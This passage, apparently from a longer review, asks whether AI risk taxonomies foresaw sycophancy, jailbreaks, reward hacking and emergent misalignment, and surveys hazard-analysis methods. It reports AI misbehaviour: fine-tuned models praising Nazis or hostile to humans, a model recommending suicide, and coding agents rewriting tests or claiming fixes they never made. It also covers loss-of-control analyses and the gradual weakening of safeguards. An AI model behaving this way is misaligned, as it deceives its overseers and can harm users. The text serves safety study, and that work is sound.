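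The researchers didn't know how any of these models had been trained, so they trained some of their own. Training on examples of compliance with harmful requests produced some misalignment, while the same amount of harmless data produced nothing comparable. Adding training material based on a written description of a well-behaved helpful-only character reduced the misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI were similarly surprised to find that their helpful-only GPT-4o sometimes recommended suicide to users who hadn't raised the subject.

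These are the closest known cases to emergent misalignment arising by accident inside a company. The misbehaviour was mostly mild, but developers rely on such models to judge whether other models are safe.

### Disputes over measurement

Most studies use the method that Betley's team introduced. They put open-ended questions to a model many times, and another AI model grades each answer for alignment and coherence. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, which describes a class project at Georgia Tech, argues that this method counts too much. It distinguishes three levels:

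- A model that has learned from risky financial advice gives risky financial advice when someone asks about money.
- The same model brings up risky investments when someone asks an open question, such as what it wishes for.
- The model becomes hostile to people in general.

The post argues that only the third level deserves to be called emergent. The students fine-tuned a small Qwen model on several ordinary datasets and read the answers that the grader had marked as misaligned. A model trained on fantasy stories had answered a question about scuba diving with rambling fiction. Another had said it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet, which is dangerous but looks like ignorance. When the students told the grader what each model had been trained on and asked it to count only the third level, the rates fell, but a little misalignment remained.

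Betley replied in the comments that he had revised the grader's instructions many times for GPT-4o and checked its decisions by hand, and that the instructions already excluded stray code. He thought the criticism mattered more for comparing the effect's strength between models than for whether the effect exists, since anyone can look for answers that clearly belong to the third level. That seems right, because a coding model that says it wants to enslave humanity isn't just carrying its programming habits into another subject.

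Percentages from different studies are hard to compare for other reasons too. Betley's figure drops from 20% to 5.9% with a different choice of questions. Wang and colleagues used a stricter definition of misalignment, which counts a wish for more power only if it is malicious or illegal, so the helpful-only Sonnet 4's answers about wanting fewer restrictions probably wouldn't have counted.

### Whether anyone foresaw it

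Evans said he wasn't aware of any theory or conceptual argument that had predicted the effect. He also mentioned the survey, which he called "little". *On Emergent Misalignment*, a February 2025 essay that collects early reactions, quotes his description of it. Researchers who didn't know the results read a long list of possible experiments and outcomes, including the real ones, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

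The survey is better evidence of what people expected than their later memories, because participants answered before they knew the result. But it was an easier test than writing a hazard list. Participants only had to recognize a plausible outcome already written down for them, whereas someone writing a list has to think of it unprompted, which the car experiments suggest people do much less well.

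After the announcement, many people said the result was obvious, though others admitted it wasn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, said he "wouldn't have called this outcome". He thought it might be good news, because it suggested that a model's good qualities are linked and that training one could strengthen the rest. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind instead concluded that developers would have to watch for unintended side effects of training.

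In later forum discussions, some people who have long worried about AI alignment raised a more careful objection. They say that they never expected training to generalize as intended, and that they would have predicted results of this kind, though they couldn't have named this particular one. They expect more such results. Their critics answer that the older worry was about alien and inscrutable goals, while these models behave like cartoon villains and are surprisingly easy to retrain.

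Several expectations from before or just after the announcement can be put through the same tests as the taxonomies.

| Expectation | Category match | Mechanism match |
|---|---|---|
| Training will generalize in strange ways | Yes | No |
| Changing some of a model's preferences will disturb others unpredictably (Colin Fraser, a commentator) | Yes | Partial: a link between preferences, but not which ones or in what direction |
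| Chatbots take their personalities from characters in the text they learned from (Roon, a pseudonymous commentator) | Yes | Close, but stated afterwards |
| The "Waluigi effect": training a chatbot to be good makes its opposite easier to bring out | Yes | Close, but about eliciting the opposite character, not about training on flawed code |

The general expectation is only a weak category match. "Strange generalization" would have covered a model that became evil, became obsessed with file copying or started to speak Latin. It gave no reason to suspect insecure code or to expect that requesting the code for a class would make a difference. The older taxonomies are no more specific. Critch and Russell's tree has a place for technology that turns out worse than its makers expected, and Yampolskiy's grid has one for designers' mistakes, but neither describes a narrow fault that broadly changes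 a model's character.

The Waluigi effect, named after the villainous double of a Nintendo hero, is a stronger candidate. Its idea that chatbots are characters with opposites had circulated on forums since 2023, but nobody seems to have used it to predict what fine-tuning on a narrow fault would do. Fraser said he had predicted the result but was still surprised, and Roon was surprised at how far the misalignment spread from bad code alone.

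None of these expectations led to a priority match either. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted research groups to scan models for unknown abilities, but they were thinking more about what a model can do than about what it is inclined to do. Someone who firmly expected strange generalization could have asked every newly fine-tuned model a wide range of unrelated questions. Betley's team did so only after their model had rated itself 40 out of 100.

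## Why the four failures were missed, and whether they were

Emergent misalignment is the only one of the four failures that the older taxonomies missed completely. One of them named reward hacking, and others came close to describing sycophancy and jailbreaks. For each failure, the table shows the best verdict among taxonomies published before researchers documented it.

| Failure | Category match | Mechanism match | Priority match |
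|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Yes | Close | Partial |
| Jailbreaks | Yes | Close | Partial |
| Reward hacking in coding agents | Yes, by name | Yes | Yes |
| Emergent misalignment | Only in categories with room for almost any training fault | No | No |

Work outside the taxonomies sometimes anticipated these failures better. Essays from 2019 and 2021 described the mechanism behind sycophancy, and developers were testing for jailbreaks shortly before the public discovered them.

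Reward hacking was also the easiest of the four to forecast, because engineers had seen programs exploit flaws in how they were scored since at least the 1990s. The 2016 list applied this known failure to new machines. Jailbreaks resembled adversarial examples, which researchers had studied since 2013, but emergent misalignment had no close precedent. Taxonomies may be better at extending known failures than at anticipating new ones, though four cases are too few to establish that.

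### Lists written for a different kind of system

Early writers often pictured a single agent that maximizes a reward its designers have written down. Amodei and colleagues focused on agents trained with rewards and systems trained on labelled examples. They acknowledged that other kinds of system were possible, but expected them to have similar problems.

This picture fits coding agents well because a test suite is a written reward, which is probably part of why the 2016 list did so well on reward hacking. It is a poor fit for chatbots. Amodei and colleagues thought that systems that only make recommendations to people typically had "relatively limited potential to cause harm". A jailbroken chatbot that explains how to attack a computer network only produces text, as does a sycophantic one that tells a user not to apologize, so in both cases the harm depends on what a person does next.

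Emergent misalignment fits the picture worst of the four failures. A model fine-tuned on insecure code does what its training rewards, but then behaves badly when someone asks about philosophy. The 2016 list names "poorly curated training data" as a cause of accidents and warns about inputs unlike those in training. But it predicts bad decisions on unfamiliar inputs, not a model that expresses a desire to enslave humanity. A theory that describes a system entirely by its reward leaves out any character that training might change.

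Picturing the wrong kind of system was only part of the problem, because lists about language models did not do much better. Weidinger and colleagues wrote only about language models, yet they traced false answers to text prediction and had no entry for emergent misalignment. In their defence, most language models in 2021 did just predict text, so they were describing the right kind of system at an earlier stage of its development.

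### Categories too broad to guide testing

Nobody can write a test for a heading as broad as "mistakes in design". Emergent misalignment matches only headings about that broad, so this explanation seems to fit it well. Slattery and colleagues found similar headings when they sorted the risks in their database. In the 2026 version, they couldn't assign a cause to "damage to political and economic institutions" because the description was too broad. They also discarded 87 entries that didn't meet their definition of a risk, such as one that read only "Governance - Regulation".

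However, broad headings may result from ignorance more than they cause it. To write a narrower heading for emergent misalignment, someone would first have had to suspect that a narrow fault could spread, and advice to be more specific wouldn't have given them that idea.

The explanation fits jailbreaks a little better. "Robustness" in the 2021 list covered both deliberate attacks and unusual events, and a developer could work on it for years without trying to talk a chatbot out of a refusal. But Hendrycks and colleagues also proposed screening models for illegal content, which is specific enough to test.

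Breadth does not help explain the case of reward hacking, which had a precise name and six described causes. It also does not explain why OpenAI released a sycophantic GPT-4o in 2025, when sycophancy already had a name and published tests.

### Lists that copied one another

Researchers who list AI risks borrow from each other. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) introduces AI safety by restating the 2016 list and then the 2021 list. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) organizes its answer to one of its problems under robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, the four headings that Hendrycks and colleagues used. The two 2024 works agree with Hendrycks and colleagues mostly because their writers had read the earlier work, so the agreement is weak evidence that the headings cover everything.

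Both of those borrowings date from 2024, though, too late to have caused a gap in a list from 2016 or 2021. The earliest lists look fairly independent. The 2016 paper cites 170 works, including two that Yampolskiy wrote or co-wrote, but not his 2015 taxonomy, and the two lists have little in common. The 2021 list grew out of the 2016 one, but it added to that list rather than just repeating it.

Copying is therefore a poor explanation for all four cases. It can't explain why the lists missed emergent misalignment, because authors who had never read each other would have missed it too. Copying would have helped with reward hacking by spreading a correct entry.

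### Training methods and mass use that came later

Jailbreaks best support the explanation that the lists came too early, since the public had few trained refusals to defeat before 2022. Mass release was also hard to foresee. In the forum essay *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a forecaster reviews surprising developments, including companies connecting early general-purpose AI to the internet and offering it to everyone. The forecaster suggests that it would be too much to expect anyone to have described this before GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but that it became foreseeable sometime between GPT-2 and GPT-3. On that timeline, being too early would excuse the lists from 2015 and 2016, but not those from 2021.

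The excuse fails even earlier for sycophancy. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an experiment that already used people's ratings to train a language model. The researchers asked workers to pick the best of four texts, and used 60,000 of these choices to train models to write summaries. The workers were told to penalize inaccuracy. Copying whole sentences from the original is an easy way to be accurate, and the workers could judge quickly by choosing whichever summary copied, so the model learned to copy. On news articles, only 2.5% of its sentences were new, compared with 96.7% in summaries written by people.

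The workers preferred the copied summaries to the human ones, and the researchers disagreed with them. So by September 2019 there was a published case of a language model learning its raters' shortcuts instead of what the researchers wanted. The researchers included Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had co-written the 2016 list. An author writing in 2021 had the material to go one step further and infer that raters also like agreement.

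Forecasting how a technology will fail is harder before it exists, but still possible. The 2016 list described how coding agents would cheat, even though they didn't exist then either.

Emergent misalignment needs a model capable enough to recognize that its training examples are bad, so it is understandable that the early lists missed it. That doesn't explain why researchers were still surprised in 2025, when they had capable models and could fine-tune them easily. They were surprised because they had no reason to think of the experiment.

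The wrong picture of the system and the missing technology together explain most of what the lists left out about jailbreaks, and some of what they left out about sycophancy. Neither explains much about emergent misalignment, where the simplest explanation is that nobody thought of it. None of the four explanations applies to reward hacking, because the 2016 list included it, but that leaves the question of why developers took so long to act.

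### Recall, precision and Yampolskiy's unlikely hazards

A list can also go wrong by including hazards that never materialize. Researchers who evaluate search engines use two measures that work for hazard lists as well:

recall = listed failures that occurred / all failures that occurred

precision = listed failures that occurred / all listed failures

Suppose a landlord lists ten possible failures. Over the next 20 years the building has five failures, four of which were on the list. The recall is 4/5, or 80%, and the precision is 4/10, or 40%. Adding entries can only raise recall, but it usually lowers precision.

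How many of the four AI failures the lists caught depends more on the standard used than on anything about the lists. Going by the best verdicts in the table, they caught all four if any category counts, three if a close description of the mechanism is enough, and one if the description has to be right.

Yampolskiy risked being more specific than the other authors. Besides the AI from an extraterrestrial signal and the cosmic ray that flips a friendliness bit, he imagined engineers uploading the brain of an "unvetted human" as the basis for an AI. The AI would then have greed and envy, and much more power than a human. As far as anyone knows, none of these has happened. Today's language models have no friendliness bit, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers.

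One of his stranger-looking entries, a hacker who flips a sign in a system meant to cure cancer, nearly came true. During the 2019 experiments, OpenAI accidentally flipped the sign of the reward while reorganizing its code. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish. But the bug also flipped the sign of a second term, which normally keeps the model close to its original way of writing, so the text stayed fluent. The workers had been giving very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and found out when it had finished.

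By the tests used for the four failures, this entry closely matches the mechanism but puts it in the wrong category. Yampolskiy classified the flipped sign as deliberate harm after deployment, but the real one was a mistake made before deployment. An engineer who had taken the entry seriously might still have added an automatic check on the sign of the reward, which would have caught the flip whether it was deliberate or accidental.

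Low precision isn't necessarily a fault. Imagine a list of 20 independent hazards, each with a 1% chance of occurring in the next ten years. The chance that none of them occurs is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

so even if every probability on the list is exactly right, its precision after ten years will most likely be zero. Some of those hazards may still deserve attention because they would be so harmful. Others may depend on technology that nobody has built yet, as with uploaded minds. And some listed hazards never cause harm because somebody read the list and fixed the problem, which counts against precision although it is the best possible outcome.

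Yampolskiy included the flipped bit because its probability "is not zero and so should be considered and addressed". That rule is too broad, since almost nothing has a probability of exactly zero, and a list based on it would never end. Each added entry also leaves less attention for the others. A better rule would weigh the probability and the harm against the cost of a safeguard. The flipped bit might still qualify, because computer memory that corrects single-bit errors is cheap and common.

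Precision is also hard to measure. "The system misinterprets a command" comes true every day, while "an AI arrives in a signal from space" would be a single, widely reported event. Vague entries like the first raise a list's precision as well as its recall, so both measures are useful only if the entries are specific enough to be proved wrong.

### What the lists set out to do

It may be unfair to say these lists "missed" anything, since a paper that sets out to present five good problems hasn't failed if a sixth appears later. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that were "ready for experimentation today", and nobody in 2016 could experiment on a chatbot trained to refuse. Hendrycks and colleagues offered "four problems ready for research". Yampolskiy did try to survey the field, but he called the result a classified list.

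The stronger claims of completeness came later, with Critch and Russell's exhaustive tree in 2023 and the MIT team's "comprehensive" review in 2024. By then sycophancy and jailbreaks were public knowledge, and reward hacking had been on a list for years. Only emergent misalignment was still undiscovered when anyone claimed full coverage. Critch and Russell had promised a category for every large-scale harm, and their tree does have one for emergent misalignment. Readers who expected a warning about each specific failure were expecting more than Critch and Russell had promised.

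Whether a failure was missed also depends on how thoroughly someone searches earlier writing. Under *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a commenter replied that texts from 2015 and 2018 had already described companies releasing ever more capable AI because it was profitable. Another commenter said they owned the 2018 book but had never noticed the relevant chapter, Chapter 22. So people had made the prediction, but it can't have prepared many others if hardly anyone read it.

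### Hindsight bias

Anyone who reads an old taxonomy today already knows what happened next. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) shows how much that knowledge can distort a reader's judgement. Fischhoff later helped run the experiments on fault trees for cars.

He gave students in Israel a short passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. It listed some facts in favour of each side, and the students estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory 33.8% on average. Those who read the same passage with an added sentence saying the British had won gave it 57.2%. A third group read a false sentence saying the Gurkas had won, which raised the estimate for a Gurka victory from 21.3% to 38.4%.

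Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in therapy. The reported outcome seemed more likely in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed less likely beforehand. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the average shift was still 9.2 points.

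Knowing the result also changed which facts seemed to matter. According to the passage, British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, students who knew no outcome rated the relevance of this fact at 4.28. Those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it 4.11.

A sentence in a taxonomy can similarly look like a forecast in hindsight. Yampolskiy warned that poor training material might leave an AI "socially inappropriate, like a human raised by wolves". His example was IBM's Watson, which had picked up swearing. The warning didn't forecast the model that learned from insecure code and praised Nazis, because it would have fitted just as well if that model had only learned to swear, or to write bad code and do nothing else odd. A reader can check a supposed forecast by writing down several other things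 that might have happened and asking whether the old sentence fits what did happen better.

In *Hindsight Bias*, a review of the research, Roese and Vohs (2012) distinguish three forms of the bias: people misremember what they predicted, think the outcome was bound to happen, or think they could have foreseen it. Published taxonomies protect well against misremembering, because the text stays the same, but much less against the other two. Roese and Vohs also report that a surprising outcome can increase the bias, but only if people find an explanation for it. The idea that fine-tuning gives a chatbot a bad character is such an explanation for emergent misalignment, which may therefore look more predictable each year.

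The evidence for hindsight bias is strong overall, but not uniform. FORRT's web page *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 study and two failed ones, from 2024 and 2025. The successful attempt, from 2021, had 890 participants and found a fairly large effect of 0.6 standard deviations. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* covers a 1977 study by Slovic and Fischhoff, which was repeated successfully with 608 participants and an effect of 0.4. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of their expectations shifted toward what had happened, but they rated the outcome as less foreseeable than they had before.

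The evidence is also mixed on whether people can correct for hindsight bias. According to the abstract of *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct their earlier point of view might reduce it. In an experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who first judged an outcome with hindsight gave it 58.85% on average. When the researchers then asked them to judge it from foresight, the average fell to 49.22%. Making the two estimates separately may work better than just trying to be fair.

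Hindsight bias can lead readers to treat a vague sentence in a list as a forecast its authors never made, or to blame them for overlooking something that now seems obvious. Fischhoff considered it "both unfair and self-defeating" to castigate people for such errors without improving the system in which they made them. Roese and Vohs add that hindsight is legitimate when people use it to plan. Developers should therefore test for sycophancy now, whether or not it was reasonable to expect anyone to do so in 2016.

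### Cases chosen because they surprised people

The four failures can't show how often lists miss hazards, because they aren't a random sample. They are well known partly because they surprised people. A hazard that somebody listed, tested for and fixed before release rarely becomes famous. The Reactor Safety Study's warning about check valves, for example, led to repairs, and few people outside the industry have heard of it.

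The distortion can be large. Suppose that lists miss a share m of all failures, and that a missed failure has a probability a of becoming well known, while a foreseen one has a probability b. Among the well-known failures, the share that lists missed is then

ma / (ma + (1 − m)b)

Suppose lists miss 10% of failures, and half of the missed failures become well known, compared with 5% of the foreseen ones. Missed failures would then make up about 53% of the well-known cases (0.05/0.095). Someone who studied only those cases would conclude that lists miss more than half of all failures.

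Even a random sample of four failures would be too small for a useful estimate of how often the lists miss a failure completely. One complete miss in four is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 80%. Researchers would need many more failures, chosen by a rule that ignores how surprising they were, such as taking every tenth entry in a record of incidents.

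## Hazard analysis methods and estimates of what they leave out

Engineers can judge a list of hazards before hundreds of failures have occurred, using methods that search a system step by step and statistical estimates of how much a search has missed. AI companies have said little about using either. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) notes that the companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards.

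### Three methods applied to a coding assistant

Suppose a company gives its programmers an AI coding assistant. A programmer describes a task, the assistant edits the code and runs the tests, and a second programmer reviews the change before it goes into the product.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team examines this system one part at a time and lists the ways each part could fail, with the causes and effects. For example, the tests might not cover a rare case, so faulty code passes. The team then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on how severe it would be, how likely it is and how hard it would be to notice. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, which helps it decide what to fix first.

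Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, object that the scores are only rankings. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the scores makes little sense. Suppose a rare security flaw scores 8 × 3 × 8 = 192, where the first number is severity, and a common but fairly harmless mistake scores 3 × 8 × 8 = 192. If the team raises both severity scores by one point, the security flaw rises to 216 and the mistake to 256.

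HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry. A team describes what should happen at each step, then applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "other than" to that description. In a chemical plant, "more" might mean too much pressure in a pipe. For the coding assistant, one step is "edit the code to fix the bug".

| Guide word | What might happen instead |
|---|---|
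| No | The assistant reports a fix but changes nothing |
| More | It also edits files that have nothing to do with the bug |
| Less | It fixes the bug in one place and leaves a copy of it in another |
| Other than | It rewrites the test that reveals the bug |

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson began developing in the 2000s, looks at who controls what. Analysts agree on the losses they want to prevent, such as a leak of customers' data, and on the states of the system that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of the controllers, the actions each one can take and the feedback each one receives. A controller can make the system unsafe by taking an action, failing to take it, taking it at the wrong time, or stopping it too soon or too late. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action or failure to act could come about.

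The reviewer, for example, controls what goes into the product. Approving a change that contains a security flaw would be an unsafe action, but a careful reviewer might do it if all the tests had passed and nothing showed that the assistant had edited them. No part of the system has broken in the ordinary sense, so a team that examines the parts separately could easily miss this hazard.

All three methods give participants questions that they must answer themselves. The HAZOP guide word "other than" is an excellent prompt for emergent misalignment, because it leads a team to ask what a model might learn from insecure code other than how to write it. But the answer surprised researchers even when they saw it written down, so a HAZOP team in 2024 would probably not have thought of it.

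### Teams that analysed the same system

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees. They divided 21 students into three groups and had them write safety requirements for software that controls train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system.

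| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of all types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

On these figures, STPA produced the most requirements per minute, although Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call it the least efficient method because it took the longest.

The shares in the first column add up to 100%, so either no two methods produced the same requirement or, more likely, the researchers counted a requirement once for each method that produced it. The column therefore compares the lengths of the lists. It can't show how much they overlapped or what all three methods missed. The experiment is modest evidence that STPA finds more, because it had only nine group reports, all by students.

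In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) measured the overlap between the risks found by two methods at a London health service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two teams of five, matched by job, worked from the same map of the service's tasks. One team spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA and found 72 risks. The other spent two hours on SWIFT, a brainstorming method that uses guide words much as HAZOP does, and found 61.

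Only 16 of the FMEA team's 72 risks had a full match on the other list, and another 14 had a partial match. None of the 12 risks that the FMEA team rated most serious and wanted to pursue had a full match. The teams differed in their members, method and time, so we can't tell which difference mattered most. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two teams used FMEA on the same process and had few risks in common, so the choice of people probably matters a lot.

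The teams also missed some of the same things. Both lists largely left out communication with other health services, particularly family doctors, apparently because the map covered only tasks under the service's own control. Earlier investigations had identified this communication as a key problem. The FMEA team raised whether patients understood their treatment, but "parked" the subject because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise. Neither team mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the service took blood samples.

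A second team and a second method therefore help less if both start from the same description of the system. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image product. They separately analyzed how developers prepare the training data, how the model works with other models, and how artists use the product. They warn that the results can change drastically with the scope. A more rigorous method would have added jailbreaks to the 2016 list by Amodei and colleagues only if they had also widened the list's scope.

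### Checks against real incidents

Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams use FMEA to examine how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. They then compared the results with 22 incidents that staff at the same hospitals had reported over three years. The teams had listed failures of the same type as 13 of the incidents, or 59%. Seven of the nine incidents they missed involved omitted doses, the most common type of failure in the records.

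This test was easier than forecasting because the incidents had happened before the analysis, at the hospitals where the teams worked. The teams still overlooked the most common failure, possibly because they looked for mistakes in each step and assumed the step would happen. HAZOP's guide word "no" would at least have prompted them to ask whether a step might not happen.

In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021), a team of seven at a British cancer centre used about 30 hours of staff time to list 36 ways that radiotherapy for lung cancer could go wrong. The list covered 25 of the 38 incidents that staff had reported over two years. Most of the other 13 were delays or problems with appointment times. The centre then added four entries to its list.

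Both studies rely on voluntary reports, so a failure that nobody noticed or reported could not count against the teams. Most of the incidents were also minor, which makes the studies better evidence about everyday failures than about rare disasters.

### STPA applied to advanced AI

Mylius describes a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. Finding these defects earlier would probably have let the company prevent at least four major incidents. That is a good result for the effort, but the judgement came after the incidents, so hindsight may have made the connection look clearer than it was.

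*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STPA to study how people could lose control of an AI system. It gives analysts a set of prompts for considering how AI might cause trouble at each point in a control loop, from the controller to the process it controls and back through the sensors. The prompts cover only a simple loop, and the paper does not fully deal with groups of AI agents, systems that improve themselves, or systems with no single controller. These include many of the cases that worry AI researchers most.

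*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company based on public documents from real ones. The paper sets aside FMEA because it focuses on individual parts, and HAZOP because it assumes well-defined steps with a clear purpose. Its STPA produced eight hazards and about 250 scenarios, condensed into about 30 types. In one type, a warning reaches the safety team too late, and in another, a controller gets accurate feedback about the wrong thing.

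OpenAI's A/B test of its sycophantic GPT-4o update fits the second type, because it accurately measured what users liked instead of what was good for them. The analysis came out a year after the update, so it can't count as a forecast. But the scenario is specific enough that a company could use it to check what each of its release tests actually measures.

Carlucci and colleagues also used a method that looks for ways ordinary work can gradually weaken safeguards. For example, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code may only check that the two agree. Over several months, a company might also relax multiple safeguards, each for a sensible reason, until problems that one safeguard used to catch get past all of them.

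They call the results exploratory, not exhaustive, and expect that other analysts would produce a different set of hazards. One copy of a language model drafted the 250 scenarios and another sorted them, which they acknowledge could have skewed the selection. They had no inside information to confirm that the hazards occur in practice. They also deliberately didn't rank the hazards, so the list could have a category or mechanism match with some later failure, but not yet a priority match.

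AI tools for hazard analysis can create hazards too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools. The hazards it identifies include a tool emailing a report with unresolved errors and someone tampering with a system description to steer the analysis.

### Pre-mortems

A pre-mortem takes much less time. Before a project starts, the team imagines that it has already failed, and everyone explains why. Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularized the technique, wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. He cited a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, but *The premortem*, an online chapter about the technique, points out that the study didn't assess the quality of people's reasons.

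The same chapter describes a 2010 experiment in which 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. A pre-mortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did. Lowering confidence is useful if people are overconfident, but they can become less confident without finding any new hazards.

*Improving Planning*, a thesis, comes closer to testing whether pre-mortems improve results. In one experiment, 52 Army cadets worked in teams on six field exercises, using a pre-mortem for half of them and the military's standard method of evaluating plans for the rest. The teams committed fewer fouls and were less fixated when they used the pre-mortem, and they took no longer. In the other experiment, 72 people evaluated a plan for an engineering task. Some did a pre-mortem and others imagined a worst-case scenario, and the two groups didn't differ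 significantly in the number of reasons and solutions they produced.

The benefit of a pre-mortem may therefore come mostly from asking people to look for trouble, rather than from having them treat the failure as a fact. It probably helps most with hazards people know about but haven't brought to mind, like the starter motors students forgot in the car experiment.

### Estimating the total from two lists

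Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and checking what share of a second catch is marked. The method, capture-recapture, also works for hazards if two teams search the same system separately.

Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The first team found 20 of the second team's 30, or two thirds. If the second team's list is a fair sample of all the hazards, then the first team found about two thirds of the total, which must be about 60. In general, if the teams find a and b hazards and have m in common, the total is

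N ≈ ab/m = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so about ten remain.

Potts and colleagues used the overlap between two teams' lists, which had 61 and 72 risks, to estimate the total number of risks. Counting each partial match as half a match gives about 23 shared risks and a total of about 191 (61 × 72 / 23). They used a slightly different formula and got 190. The teams had found about 110 different risks between them, so by this estimate about 80 were still missing. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as the same risk. Counting only full matches would raise it to roughly 270, and counting every partial match as a full one would lower it to about 150.

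A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the teams search independently. Suppose the system has 100 hazards, but both teams have the same training, which prepares them to see only 60. One team finds 40 of those 60, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The formula gives 60, as before, and leaves out the other 40. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, as they probably did for Potts and colleagues, whose teams worked from the same map. If two teams divide the work between them, the estimate is too high, because their lists overlap less than they would by chance.

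With teams from the same background, a large estimate is still a useful warning that much is missing. A small one is weak reassurance.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind of incident

Another estimate needs only one record of incidents. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and it is now known as Good-Turing estimation. If n is the number of incidents on record and f₁ is the number that are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about

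f₁/n

If 25 of 500 recorded incidents are one of a kind, the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 25/500, or about one in 20 (5%). The estimate treats each of the 500 as equally likely to have arrived last. The last one would have been new only if no other incident on record was like it, which is true of 25 of them.

Good-Turing estimation still counts a surprise after somebody has named it, until a second one like it occurs, whereas Kaplan and Garrick's residual category always shows zero. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) also shows that the Good-Turing estimate is slightly too high on average. For a company deciding whether to release a product, an overestimate is safer than an underestimate.

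The estimate doesn't show how many kinds of incident remain unseen or how harmful they are. It also depends on how finely people sort the incidents. If they record every detail, nearly every incident is one of a kind and the estimate approaches 100%. If they use only the headings "misuse" and "malfunction", it falls to zero. When someone posts a jailbreak online and thousands of people copy it, n goes up but f₁ doesn't. The estimate then falls, although nobody has learned anything about the jailbreaks still to come.

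Above all, the estimate requires the next incident to come from the same mix as the earlier ones. Suppose all 500 incidents involved chatbots that could only write text, and the developer then lets its chatbot edit files and run programs. The 5% figure no longer applies, because the old record couldn't include any deleted files. Using only recent incidents would help, but there may be too few of them for a reliable estimate. Predicting further ahead is harder even when the mix stays the same. In tests on Shakespeare's vocabulary, *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) found that estimates driven by words seen only once became more variable as researchers used them to predict more new text.

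### Uses in software testing and red teaming

Software testing suits Good-Turing estimation better, because testers can run an unchanged program as often as they like. They often use a fuzzer, a tool that automatically generates many inputs to see whether any of them makes the program fail. *STADS* (2018) treats a program's different responses as species and estimates the chance that the next input will reveal a new one. If the fuzzer has found no errors, the estimate puts an upper limit on the remaining risk, but only for errors that the fuzzer can find. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that the estimate holds only for attackers whose tools and resources are no better than the tester's.

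*SoK* (2026), a review of how well language models find security flaws, cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. By capture-recapture reasoning, so little overlap between searchers suggests that a great many flaws remain, although the searchers may simply be looking in different places. It is also unclear whether searching depletes the supply of flaws. Researchers found no clear decline in mature software generally, but did find one in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits.

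Researchers have also begun to use capture-recapture in work on AI. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) uses it to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions are missing from its logs, though so far only with synthetic data. The paper cites a review of ten years of research on capture-recapture in software inspections, and a study that estimates how complete security audits by language models are.

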